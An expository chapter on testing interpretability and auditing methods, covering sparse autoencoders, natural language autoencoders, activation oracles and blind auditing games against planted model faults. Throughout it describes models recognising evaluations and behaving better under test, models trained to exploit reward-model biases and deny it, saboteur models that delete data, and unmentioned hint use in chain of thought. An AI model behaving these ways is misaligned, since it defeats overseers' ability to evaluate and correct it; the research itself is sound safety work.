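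The benchmark includes part of RAVEL, which Jing Huang and colleagues introduced in 2024 to test whether methods can separate different facts about the same entity. Suppose we replace the part of the activations for Paris that holds its continent with the corresponding part for Tokyo. The model should place Paris in Asia but still give its language as French. Half of the test prompts ask about the swapped attribute and half about something else, so replacing the entire activation scores badly.

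| Method | Position of the right answer (Gemma-2) | A city's continent (Gemma-2) | Carried digit (Llama-3.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 77% | 75% | 54% |
| Selected neurons | 63% | 66% | 47% |
| Selected SAE features | 51% | 64% | 38% |
| Whole activation | 44% | 48% | 35% |

These are averages across layers. Distributed alignment search has an advantage because it builds its directions for the variable. The comparison between neurons and SAE features is fairer, since the researchers chose both with the same procedure and the same training examples. Rewriting the activations as SAE features brought no improvement. "Neuron" here means any single number in an activation list, including those in the residual stream, so the result doesn't directly support Cammarata's claim about the legibility of MLP neurons.

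A low score is ambiguous when the correct answer is unknown. For the carried digit, methods tested on Gemma-2 did no better than chance. Mueller and colleagues point out that the model may not use a carry at all, in which case no method could find it, or it may store the carry in a form these methods can't detect.

In the 2025 competition, one team used low-dimensional and non-linear alignments to achieve what Arad and colleagues call significant gains on this track. A non-linear alignment may find variables that a single direction misses, but it can also do some of the computation itself. MIB scores entries on inputs that the entrants haven't seen, so an alignment can't succeed by memorising pairs. It would still be worth fitting the same alignment to a deliberately wrong account and to an untrained network.

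### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

An SAE takes far more computation to train than a probe, so researchers need a reason to prefer it, and comparing SAEs only with each other can't provide one. SAEBench, a 2025 benchmark, is useful for choosing between SAE designs, but Mueller and colleagues note that it evaluates only SAEs. AxBench, also from 2025, compares SAEs with other methods, including prompting and simple probes. It tests how well methods detect a concept in a model's activations and how well they steer the model's output towards it. SAEs did poorly against the simple steering methods, a result Mueller and colleagues consider consistent with their own.

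Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and then cut back. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which the team published in December 2025, explains why. The team had mostly measured progress by how accurately an SAE could rebuild activations from a few features. New designs improved this measure. A perfect reconstruction would have been valuable, but it was unclear what an SAE with a slightly smaller error could do that the previous one couldn't.

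The team learned more from testing SAEs on practical tasks. It had predicted that a probe built on a few SAE features would work better on unfamiliar inputs than one built on raw activations, because readable features should be less likely to reflect chance patterns in the training data. This prediction was mostly false. SAEs also performed poorly at unlearning, removing particular knowledge from a model.

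SAE features cannot contain more information than the activations, since the SAE computes them from the activations and loses some detail. They can only make the right pattern easier to learn, for instance from few examples or under changed conditions. Unfamiliar inputs were therefore a fair test of SAEs, and the negative result there is stronger evidence against them than a tie on ordinary inputs would be.

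The loan auditor could run the same comparison. Suppose the training data includes no self-employed applicants. A probe on raw activations identifies the district of 80% of employees and 71% of self-employed applicants, while a probe on SAE features gets 76% and 70%. The SAE probe's accuracy drops less on the self-employed, but it is still less accurate on both groups, so the auditor has no reason to use it.

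### Searching for unknown concepts

Google DeepMind defends SAEs as tools for discovery. Unlike a probe, an SAE can reveal a concept nobody thought to label. The team gives three examples: features for whether a model can recall facts about a person or thing, signs of planning that doesn't appear in the model's output, and a hidden goal that researchers had trained into a model. Once researchers have a specific concept to study, the team recommends building a dataset for it rather than using an SAE.

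This defence is reasonable, and none of the benchmark results above refute it, because they all specify the concept in advance. But the evidence for it consists of successes chosen after the fact, so we can't tell how many other features looked just as interesting and yielded nothing. Many SAE features in the Pythia experiments did not have the effect their labels implied, so a search through thousands of features is likely to produce many false leads.

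A fair test of discovery would give two groups of investigators the same model and the same amount of time, give only one group an SAE, and count each group's correct findings. Experiments with planted behaviours can provide the correct answers. At the bank, the SAE might reveal a feature for applicants who recently changed employer, which the auditor had no reason to look for. The auditor would then collect such applications, fit an ordinary probe and intervene on the result.

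### The case for proxy tasks

DeepMind's team had set out to reverse-engineer networks as completely as possible. Its experience with SAEs led it to argue that researchers should judge their work by proxy tasks. A proxy task is an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards a goal researchers can't measure directly, such as preventing future models from behaving differently when they are being tested. A proxy task is good if success on it would make the researchers believe they were closer to the goal.

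The team's main example comes from Anthropic, where Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing alignment tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0% because the model was recognising the tests and choosing its most ethical response. Anthropic's researchers found a direction for evaluation awareness by calculating the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting prompts. When they subtracted this direction while the model was running, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better than this simple technique, although researchers had invested years in them in the hope that they would find cleaner directions.

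For this reason the team recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probes and reading the model's chain of thought, and turning to complex ones only when those fail. The team also accepts proxy tasks that test explanations rather than solve practical problems. For example, a researcher who claims to know why a model acts deceptively can predict the smallest change to the prompt that would stop it, and then try it. A vague or mistaken explanation would usually fail this test, however good it sounded.

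Critics have objected that this approach could discourage basic science. One comment published with *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that curiosity drives the most important discoveries and that Newton or Darwin could not have said in advance what their work would be good for. Another commenter replied that most progress comes from modest improvements. The team does allow research driven by curiosity, but for only about two weeks before the researcher looks for a proxy task to check the findings. It also considers full reverse-engineering one worthwhile bet among several, though it would judge that by results on tasks too. Judging work this way seems sound for methods that people already want to use, but harsh for a theory that may need years before it predicts anything.

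### What a good proxy score can miss

A method can score well on a benchmark by relying on a shortcut. DeepMind's team gives the example of a lie detector that responds only to explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now. This detector would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss a model that deceives people without announcing it. The more researchers optimise for the benchmark, the more likely they are to end up with a detector like this.

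The 8% for Sonnet 4.5 has a related problem. Subtracting a direction might make the model behave worse by suppressing its awareness of the test or by disturbing it in some other way. The team calls this a core difficulty. Subtracting random directions of the same size would help, since a similar rise in misaligned behaviour would suggest general disruption. But the true rate outside tests would still be unknown, so the 8% can't be used as a known answer for scoring methods.

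Tasks can also stop being good proxies as models change. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of the team's proposal, broadly supports it but objects that it doesn't explain how a researcher would notice this. The team advises researchers to keep trying to disprove their own results, for instance by testing on different kinds of data, and to replace a task that no longer tracks the goal. Barez and colleagues list the fidelity of proxies among the field's open problems. Researchers can partly guard against this problem by reserving several tasks that nobody uses for development. If a method keeps improving on the main task but not on the reserved ones, the main task has probably stopped tracking the goal.

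Suppose the auditor wants to know whether an account of the loan model captures the effect of postcodes. As a proxy task, the auditor uses the account to predict which refusals will become approvals when the employer's district changes, on a sample where half of them do. The predictions are correct in 90% of cases. But refusals that only just missed the threshold are the easiest to flip, and a rule that uses only the score's distance from the threshold gets 87%, so most of the account's success could come from the same shortcut. The auditor should repeat the test on applicants with nearly identical scores, where the simple rule no longer helps, and see whether the account still does better than guessing.

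## Checking descriptions of a model's internal state in words

The auditor scored an account of the loan model by using it to predict the model's decisions. Researchers score a feature's label in much the same way, by testing how well the label alone predicts when the feature is active.

### Feature labels

Suppose the bank also has a language model that reads applicants' covering letters, and the auditor wants to label one of the model's features. A second language model reads the passages that activate the feature most strongly and proposes a label. A third model gets only the label and some new text, and predicts the feature's activation on every word. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

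Suppose the actual activations in "The rent on the flat rose" are 0, 8, 0, 0, 4 and 0. The model predicts 0, 10, 0, 0, 0 and 0 from the label "the word rent", which gives a correlation of 0.88. It predicts 0, 10, 0, 0, 5 and 0 from the label "rented homes", which gives a correlation of 1 because correlation ignores scale.

A description's score depends heavily on the new text used to test it. The description "the word rent" will score too well if the auditor tests only the passages that activate the feature most strongly and "rent" has the highest activation in all of them. "Housing" will score well unless the text also mentions mortgages, which don't activate this feature. A good test therefore includes text that activates the feature weakly and related text that doesn't activate it. Even a perfect score is evidence only about when the feature is active, not about what it does, as Goel and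 colleagues showed with the two "green" features.

### Natural language autoencoders

A label covers one feature, while an activation can contain many. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method that describes a whole activation in a few short paragraphs. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, built it from two copies of the target model, the model under study. The first becomes an activation verbalizer and the second an activation reconstructor, which turns the verbalizer's text back into an activation. Training works like this:

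1. The target model processes a text, and the researchers save its activation *h* at one token, usually about two thirds of the way through the layers.
2. The verbalizer receives *h* in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes an explanation.
3. The reconstructor reads the explanation, without seeing *h*, and produces an estimate *ĥ*.
4. The loss is the average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖². The reconstructor learns to reduce it by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for explanations that lead to a smaller error.

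The researchers report reconstruction quality as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

Here *h̄* is the average activation. A reconstructor that always produces the average scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. If the numerator of the fraction is 0.15 and the denominator is 0.50, the FVE is 0.70. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

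The loss does not require the explanation to be readable, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the FVE rose. The researchers therefore begin by training the verbalizer to imitate summaries of the source texts by Claude Opus 4.5, which brings the FVE to 0.3–0.4. They also penalise it for drifting too far from that starting point. The prompt for the summaries asked Opus to say what a language model reading the text must be "thinking about". An explanation that sounds like a report of the model's thoughts may sound that way because of this prompt, and the researchers acknowledge that it introduces unknown biases.

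### Why good reconstruction doesn't prove a true description

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that successful reconstruction shows only that the text contains enough information to identify the activation. A text can identify an activation while describing it wrongly. Suppose the verbalizer names a particular king whenever a passage concerns Korean royal records, whether or not he appears in it. The reconstructor trains on these explanations, so it learns to turn the king's name into an activation for Korean royal records, and naming him improves the reconstruction score even when he isn't in the passage.

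According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), explanations from a similar system by a researcher named Chalnev identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mostly as confirmation that the round trip worked, not that the descriptions were good. Simple probes classified the same activations more accurately.

Scoring explanations by reconstruction can also fail to reward true statements. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an activation of length 1 that is equally likely to point left, right, up or down. The explanation "horizontal" is true and rules out half the possibilities. But left and right average to zero, so the reconstructor's best guess has an expected squared error of 2 with or without the explanation.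 The paper's alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation to clean up, which makes such partial information useful. In the paper's tests, Flow-NLA kept much of the explanations' usefulness and slowed the growth of unsupported claims.

Lek and colleagues had a judge model check the explanations from four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of their claims were unsupported or contradicted by the source text. The explanations still carried a lot of information about the text. Another judge, which saw only the explanations, answered classification questions about the text with 79–86% accuracy and picked its true continuation from ten options 97–99% of the time.

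Some of the unsupported claims may be true of the activation, for instance if they concern words the model expects next, so these percentages don't measure the rate of confabulation about the model's internal state. It's unclear whether training makes the problem worse. When Lek and colleagues trained autoencoders for three open models, an index of unsupported claims and writing defects rose with the FVE, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.96. But any two quantities that rise during training will correlate, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a roughly constant rate of false claims for their Claude models.

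### Four checks

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first looked for hidden codes. If the verbalizer passed information to the reconstructor through a code in the choice or order of words, rewording the explanation should destroy the code and lower the FVE. Paraphrasing the snippets, shuffling them and translating them into French lowered it only slightly. Summarising them and removing contradictions lowered it much more, but these changes also remove information. This is good evidence against a code in the wording, but not against one in the content, such as the name of the wrong king, which would survive translation.

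A judge model extracted claims about the source text from each explanation, checked them against the text, and marked them as true or false. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about details. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* gives the figures as about 64% for general topics and 24% for specific quotes or numbers. Most false claims were related to the text. For example, one explanation of a passage about Korean records named a specific historical source that the passage didn't mention. On average, deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show which claims in a single explanation were true.

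A third clue is whether a claim is repeated. The researchers generated explanations for the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims appearing at several tokens were more likely to be true. But neighbouring activations share much of their content, so the verbalizer can repeat a mistake at all ten tokens. Like the comparison with the input, this check was validated only on claims about the text. Claims about what the model believes or intends might be more or less reliable, and nobody can check them against a known answer.

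Steering tests a description more directly against the model's internal state. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the explanation of its activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the explanation, then put both versions through the reconstructor. They added the difference between the two reconstructed activations to the model's own activation at that token. At high enough strength, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often chose "mouse" or "house". The intervention worked only about half the time, and some completions were incoherent. Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6.

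The edit may only have made the model more likely to write "mouse". A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt rewarded even numbers, the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 usually gave an even one without mentioning the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steering with the difference increased the share of odd answers more than steering with a random direction did. Neither word names a number, so the effect must have passed through something that links reward to the choice of answer. But the original behaviour was fragile and didn't replicate through Anthropic's public interface. The experiment also tests the edited direction more directly than the rest of the explanation, which could be false without affecting the result.

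### Measuring evaluation awareness

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used these explanations to measure whether Opus 4.6 recognised that it was being tested when it didn't say so. For each transcript, they generated an explanation for each of 50 random tokens from the model's responses. A grader model flagged the transcript if any explanation referred to a test or benchmark. Its judgements matched those of two researchers on 97% of 186 explanations. A separate grader checked the model's own words for awareness of being tested.

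Nobody can observe what the model believes, so the researchers tried three changes that should make it more or less likely to believe it was being tested.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) first compared tests with ordinary use, taking transcripts from seven alignment evaluations, nine capability evaluations and real users. The method flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. The rates included 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding and 26% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Among transcripts from real users, the method flagged under 1% of ordinary conversations on Claude.ai and 2 of 50 transcripts (4%) from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Both of the flagged Claude Code transcripts were conversations about designing evaluations.

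For the second comparison, they steered the model by adding or subtracting a direction for evaluation awareness while it worked on six evaluations. They found the direction from two contrasting prompts, as Anthropic's researchers had for Sonnet 4.5. On all six evaluations, measured awareness rose with positive steering and fell with negative steering. In older transcripts from nine alignment evaluations, measured awareness was almost absent to begin with on six and fell steadily on the other three as negative steering increased.

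The third change made the prompts of 11 evaluations more realistic. For example, an exam question about a chemical compound became a message from someone who had just made the compound in the lab. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

The researchers warn that the measure isn't calibrated, so a rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model thinks it is being tested 20% of the time. They recommend using the rates only to compare evaluations or conditions. The rate depends partly on how many tokens are checked. If each explanation independently had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the rule would flag 4.9% of transcripts with 50 tokens and 18% with 200. The rule can also miss awareness. On a test of whether the model would blackmail an engineer, the model's output mentioned suspicions of being tested more often than the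 explanations did, and even explanations for tokens next to those remarks didn't mention them.

The 5% threshold is also close to the noise. Two flagged transcripts out of 50 give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 13%, so a rate of 6% on some evaluation would be weak evidence. The 26% on SWE-bench Verified is much stronger evidence. The three comparisons support the claim that the measure responds to evaluation awareness, but none is conclusive. More realistic prompts and real conversations contain different text, so the verbalizer might have inferred from traces of the text that it looked like a test, even if the target model had not. Steering adds a direction for tests to the activations, so it shows only that the verbalizer can detect that direction once it has been added. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that the verbalizer is less able to draw its own conclusions because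 it sees only one activation.

### What the activations add to the text

It is well established that earlier verbalizers could have been working from the text. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) examined a common benchmark in which a verbalizer receives activations from a text about, say, the United States, and has to name the country's currency. They gave an ordinary language model the same questions with the text instead of the activations. With Llama 3.1, this baseline was right 64% of the time on average, the same as a trained verbalizer. With Ministral, the baseline scored 68% and the verbalizer 61%. Success on this benchmark therefore isn't evidence that a verbalizer has read anything from the activations beyond what was in the input text.

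They also trained target models on facts about invented people that the verbalizers had not learned. When the names and attributes were both made up, the verbalizers got nothing right. In another version, the researchers shuffled realistic attributes among the people, so that a person's name no longer gave a clue to their country or favourite food. The verbalizers' answers matched the stereotypes better than they matched what the target had learned. In a final test, only the verbalizer had learned the invented facts. Its answers still included them, with 12–45% accuracy for the trained version, although a faithful description of the target would have left them out.

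Later results for natural language autoencoders are better in one respect. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked the small model Qwen3-8B for the age group of a blog's author, the period of a piece of prose and the native language of an essay's writer. For almost all of 32 ways of asking, the model was more accurate when it read explanations of its activations than when it read the text itself. The explanations therefore revealed information that the model didn't report when asked directly. But the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 was far more accurate still using only the text, so an overseer with access to a stronger model might not need the explanations for this purpose.

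Bazzani and Mossing also tried to reduce confabulation by rewarding true claims about the text and penalising false ones. When they did this throughout training, the explanations became vague and full of hedges. Doing it only for a short period at the end worked better and made checkable claims substantially more accurate. Accuracy of individual claims is a poor target by itself, since a verbalizer can raise it by claiming less.

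A harder test is whether an explanation helps predict what the model would do in other circumstances. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected behaviours from realistic conversations and changed the prompts to find what caused them. In one case, the open model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

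They then gave a language model a transcript and a proposed change, and asked whether the change would alter the behaviour. Some versions of this predictor could also use natural language autoencoders, SAEs or activation oracles, which answer questions about activations. None of these tools led to better predictions than the transcript alone, although all three had helped investigators find behaviours that researchers had trained into a model. This result held for two target models and for predictors from three companies. The explanations usually mentioned both the changed part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they almost never connected the two. The autoencoder's output explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the claims about changes that did affect the behaviour. An auditor who reads "max/min" and "wrong range" in an explanation still has to rename the parameters to find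 out whether one caused the other.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a verbalizer trained to answer specific questions, such as whether the model represents its input as a test. With an autoencoder, the user has to wait for a topic to come up. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles on about a million examples, consisting of questions about system prompts, yes-or-no classifications, and predictions of the words before or after the activations. They tested the oracles on models with secrets that didn't appear in the input. On models trained to hint at a word without writing it, an oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used a model's internals.

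They also repeated the test with invented people, giving the target model only a person's name. Oracles for open models named the person's attributes about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for an untrained version, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. This is some evidence that oracles can read knowledge that only the target has. But the error rates are high, and the researchers warn that oracles often answer when they have little to go on.

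The answers depend strongly on how the user asks. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The model usually recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. Jo gave an oracle activations that included the recommendation itself and asked about them in three ways:

| Question | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| What answer is this model going to give? | 2 of 16 |
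| What is the model recommending? | 7 of 16 |
| Is the model going to say walk or drive? | 11 of 16 |

Anyone who had tried only the first question might have concluded that the activations didn't contain the answer. The third question forces a choice even when the activations are irrelevant. On activations from unrelated texts, the oracle answered "drive" 19 times out of 23, so only "walk" was an informative answer in this experiment. The samples are small and come from one question and one model, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that simple rewording changed their own oracles' scores by about 10%.

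An auditor who uses an activation oracle should test each wording on activations where the answer is known, and on unrelated activations to find the answer the oracle gives by default. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) also asks each question with the options in both orders and averages the results. Torrielli (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, found that oracles' stated confidence had no useful relation to their accuracy. When the user could list the possible answers, scoring each one directly gave better accuracy and a better measure of confidence. Open questions can also produce vague answers, which *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) notes are impossible to falsify.

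### The global-workspace paper

A trained verbalizer can add knowledge of its own, so there is a case for a much simpler read-out. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, which turns an activation into a ranked list of words. For each layer, they measured how a small change in the activation at one token shifts the final layer at that token and all later ones. They averaged these effects over 1,000 prompts:

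*J* = average of ∂*h*_final / ∂*h*

The method multiplies an activation by *J* and applies the model's usual output step. On average across contexts, the activation would make the model more likely to output the top words at some point. Averaging removes effects specific to one prompt.

The paper takes its title from a theory of human consciousness in which a small amount of information becomes available to many processes in the brain at once. Gurnee and colleagues claim that the words in the lens play a similar functional role in a language model, but take no position on whether the model has experiences. To show that the model uses these representations, they intervened on them. One intervention swaps the amounts of two words in an activation and leaves everything else unchanged. Another suppresses the whole set of lens representations. With the set suppressed, the model could still write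 fluently and understand its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning that it had to do internally.

The suppression result is the more informative of the two for words the model never outputs. The lens finds directions by their average effect on the output, so a change in the output after a swap is partly built into the method, while an effect on intermediate reasoning is not.

The researchers also used the lens on two models deliberately trained to have known faults. It showed "reward" and "bias" in a model that exploited biases in the systems that scored it during training, and "secretly" and "trick" in a model disposed to write malicious code. The researchers then tested a prediction that if models reason with representations of things they might say, training a model to state ethical principles when interrupted should also improve its behaviour when nobody interrupts it. The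 model's behaviour did improve, and removing the new representations largely reversed the improvement.

The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache commented on the paper in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) after several exchanges with one of its researchers, and it changed partly in response to their questions. This is more outside scrutiny than most interpretability papers get before publication, though it isn't a replication. Apart from some extensions, the lens covers only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. When the output includes "reward" and "bias", the reader still has to judge whether the model is pursuing the reward or only recognising the topic.

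### Whether a chain of thought mentions the hint

Many language models describe their reasoning in a chain of thought, without any extra tool. This description is easy to read, but it can leave out what determined the answer. To test for this, researchers add a hint to the prompt, such as a suggested answer. They select the questions where the hint changes the model's answer and count how often the chain of thought mentions the hint.

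Suppose the bank's language model refuses 200 applications, and the auditor reruns them with a note that the branch manager favours approval. The model now approves 50, and the note appears in its reasoning for 15 of these, or 30%. But the auditor also has to rerun the applications without the note, because the model's answers vary from run to run. If 10 refusals become approvals in this second rerun, the note probably caused only about 40 of the 50 changes. The share of those 40 in which the reasoning mentions the note could be as high as 15/40, or 38%.

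Published rates are similar. Jo reports a 2025 finding by Chen and colleagues that reasoning models mentioned a hint in only 25–39% of the cases where they had demonstrably used one. An overseer who relied on the chain of thought to reveal such influences would have missed most of them. Mentioning a hint doesn't prove that it influenced the answer either, since a model can discuss a hint and then give the answer it would have given anyway.

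Internal descriptions have not yet solved the problem of telling whether a cue caused a model's answer. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with the right answer marked by a black square, then one with a wrong answer marked. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the mark to see whether the answer changed. A judge then tried to tell from the autoencoder's explanation whether the mark had been responsible. The judge's performance stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 training steps, and none of their changes to the method clearly helped. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used a similar task, but they tested whether the squares marked the right answers, which is a fact about the text. Bazzani and Mossing tested what the model would have done without the mark, and they suggest that a model's activations may contain little information about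 that.

Hints are also an unusually easy case, because researchers know in advance which cause to look for. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues cite a method for improving models' explanations that raised scores by 35 percentage points on hint tests but only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions. A good score on planted hints therefore doesn't show that a chain of thought will reveal causes nobody planted, such as the parameter names that misled Gemma.

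## Testing whether investigators can find a planted behaviour

Someone auditing a new model doesn't know in advance what is wrong with it, if anything. Researchers test how well people can find out through blind audits, also called auditing games, in which one team trains a fault into a model and other people try to find it.

### Running a blind audit

Suppose the bank wants to know whether its auditor could catch a hidden preference in the language model that reads covering letters. The test would go like this:

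1. A separate team trains a copy of the model to favour applicants who mention a golf club, and to deny this when asked. The team writes down the behaviour and what a report must include to count as finding it.
2. The team also prepares benign copies, which go through similar training without the preference.
3. Investigators who don't know the answer examine the copies for a fixed time. Some have black-box access, so they see only inputs and outputs. Others have white-box access, so they can also read the activations, and some can search the training data.
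4. Each investigator submits a report, and a grader compares it with the written answer.

If investigators with white-box access find the preference in 12 of 20 attempts and those with black-box access find it in 5 of 20, the difference estimates how much the extra access helps. The test also needs the benign copies to measure how often investigators report a preference that nobody planted, because without them an investigator who called every model suspicious would get a perfect score.

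*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included such controls. The researchers trained three versions of an internal Anthropic model to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and added two benign versions. An automated agent tested all five, and a researcher then had two hours to review the results. The researcher classified every model correctly, which would happen about 3% of the time by tossing a coin for each model. The agent's own summaries and scores singled out only one saboteur. The agent had usually flagged sabotage in individual transcripts, but it lost that evidence when summarising thousands of them.

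This was an easy test, because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide their sabotage. Three successes out of three are also weak evidence of a high detection rate, because an audit that catches only 37% of saboteurs would still catch three in a row 5% of the time.

### A model that exploits its graders

The best-known blind audit used a model that concealed its behaviour. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to exploit reward models. A reward model scores another model's answers during training. Training encourages high-scoring answers, so the model being trained can learn to exploit any bias in the scores.

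Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe training the model in two stages. In the first, the model read synthetic documents about an invented University of Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. According to the documents, reward models give higher scores to recipes that include chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. In the second stage, the researchers trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so.

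Researchers can test whether the model has learned a general objective or only a list of habits by leaving some biases out of the second stage. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B and left out five biases. Their version exploited those five too, although it had been trained only on descriptions of them.

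Four human teams investigated the original model, and three found the hidden objective. With so few teams, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 30% to 95%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that success depended crucially on access to the training data. The data included documents that stated the hidden objective, so an investigator could find it by searching for the right phrase. The SAE evidence was not independent of these documents, because the researchers had trained their SAE on them. If a badly designed reward caused a fault, the training data might not contain any document describing it.

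The replication shows that a tool that worked on one model can fail on a model trained differently. One black-box technique has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. Another has it continue a text about an assistant that behaves strangely. With the original model, these revealed information about the biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples, respectively. Sheshadri and colleagues took 100 samples with each technique from the replica after its training in concealment, and almost none revealed anything. The drop from 11.4% is too large to be chance, but the drop from 1.2% could easily be, since a 1.2% rate would produce no hits in 100 samples about 30% of the time.

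Using an SAE that hadn't been trained on the synthetic documents, they also found a feature that was active when the replica exploited several different biases. In the original Llama, the same feature responded mainly to technical and scientific text. Nobody ran a blind audit on the replica, so it's unclear whether an investigator would have recognised what the feature meant.

### Automated investigators

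People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore gave the game to an agent, a language model that works over many steps using tools, which here included chat, data analysis and interpretability methods. A single agent found the hidden objective 13% of the time and often fixated on an early idea. Pooling the findings of many parallel agents raised the success rate to 42%. The researchers had developed the agent on this same game, so both rates may be lower on an unfamiliar model.

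Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the game to test whether natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words, help an agent. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with the hidden objective. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the investigator because it hadn't learned about the original study. Depending on the condition, the investigator could talk to the target, read the autoencoder's explanations, inspect SAE features, or search some or all of the training data.

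Both the autoencoder and the SAE were trained on generic text that didn't include the Oxford documents. Earlier agents had succeeded with an SAE trained on the target's own data but failed with one that wasn't trained on those documents. The successful SAE may therefore have helped partly by letting the agents search for text that revealed the planted behaviour.

The agent had to identify the root cause and list as many of the resulting behaviours as it could. A report succeeded if it established that the target had learned about its reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon, so noticing a behaviour such as the chocolate was not enough. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports. An earlier rubric had given too little credit for evidence from a model's internals, so the researchers added a clause about such evidence. Two of them then graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the rubric until Claude's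 grades agreed with theirs. They froze the rubric before using it to grade all the runs.

The extra clause is reasonable, since a report can be right without quoting the training data, but it favours the kind of evidence that the new tool provides. The 22 reports can't give an independent error rate, because the researchers tuned the rubric on them. Even perfect agreement on 22 fresh reports would be consistent with an error rate of about 13%. A better check would be to freeze the rubric and then grade a second sample by hand, without knowing which tools the agent had used.

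The value of each tool depended on what data the agent could search:

| Training data available | Effect of adding the autoencoder | Effect of adding the SAE |
|---|---|---|
| None | Agents could find the root cause, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed | No reliable gain |
| Pretraining data only | No benefit, because search alone did well | No reliable gain |
| All training data | Higher success rate | No reliable gain |

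In a typical successful run without training data, the agent got the target to put chocolate in a recipe and then read explanations that linked this to known reward-model biases. The SAE showed features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. The autoencoder helped the agent make this connection but did not significantly increase the number of biased behaviours the agent found.

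Agents with access to only the pretraining data did better than agents with access to everything. The Oxford documents were in the pretraining data, and an agent that searched there for "reward model" usually found them almost immediately. Agents that also had the later training data mostly searched that instead, apparently because they expected faults to originate there.

The autoencoder's verbalizer started as a copy of the target, so its weights already contained information from the Oxford documents. When an explanation mentions the study, that information may come from the verbalizer's weights rather than the activation. Such an explanation can still help investigators find the root cause, since the target learned from the same documents, but it doesn't establish that the target was representing reward models while it wrote the recipe. Researchers could test this by giving the same verbalizer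 activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5. If its explanations still mentioned the study, the information could not have come from those activations.

The researchers also knew which part of the model to examine, and read activations from just before its midpoint, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. The output of autoencoders trained on activations from about two thirds of the way through the model mentioned specific biases but not reward models. An auditor facing an unknown fault wouldn't know which layer to choose, and would have to try several or accept a lower chance of success.

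### Comparing tools across many models

A result from one game may depend on quirks of its target model. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour is to flatter every user, and another is to favour Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. They taught each behaviour to some models through documents that described it and to others through conversations that demonstrated it. They then trained the models not to confess, using two methods, one more effective than the other.

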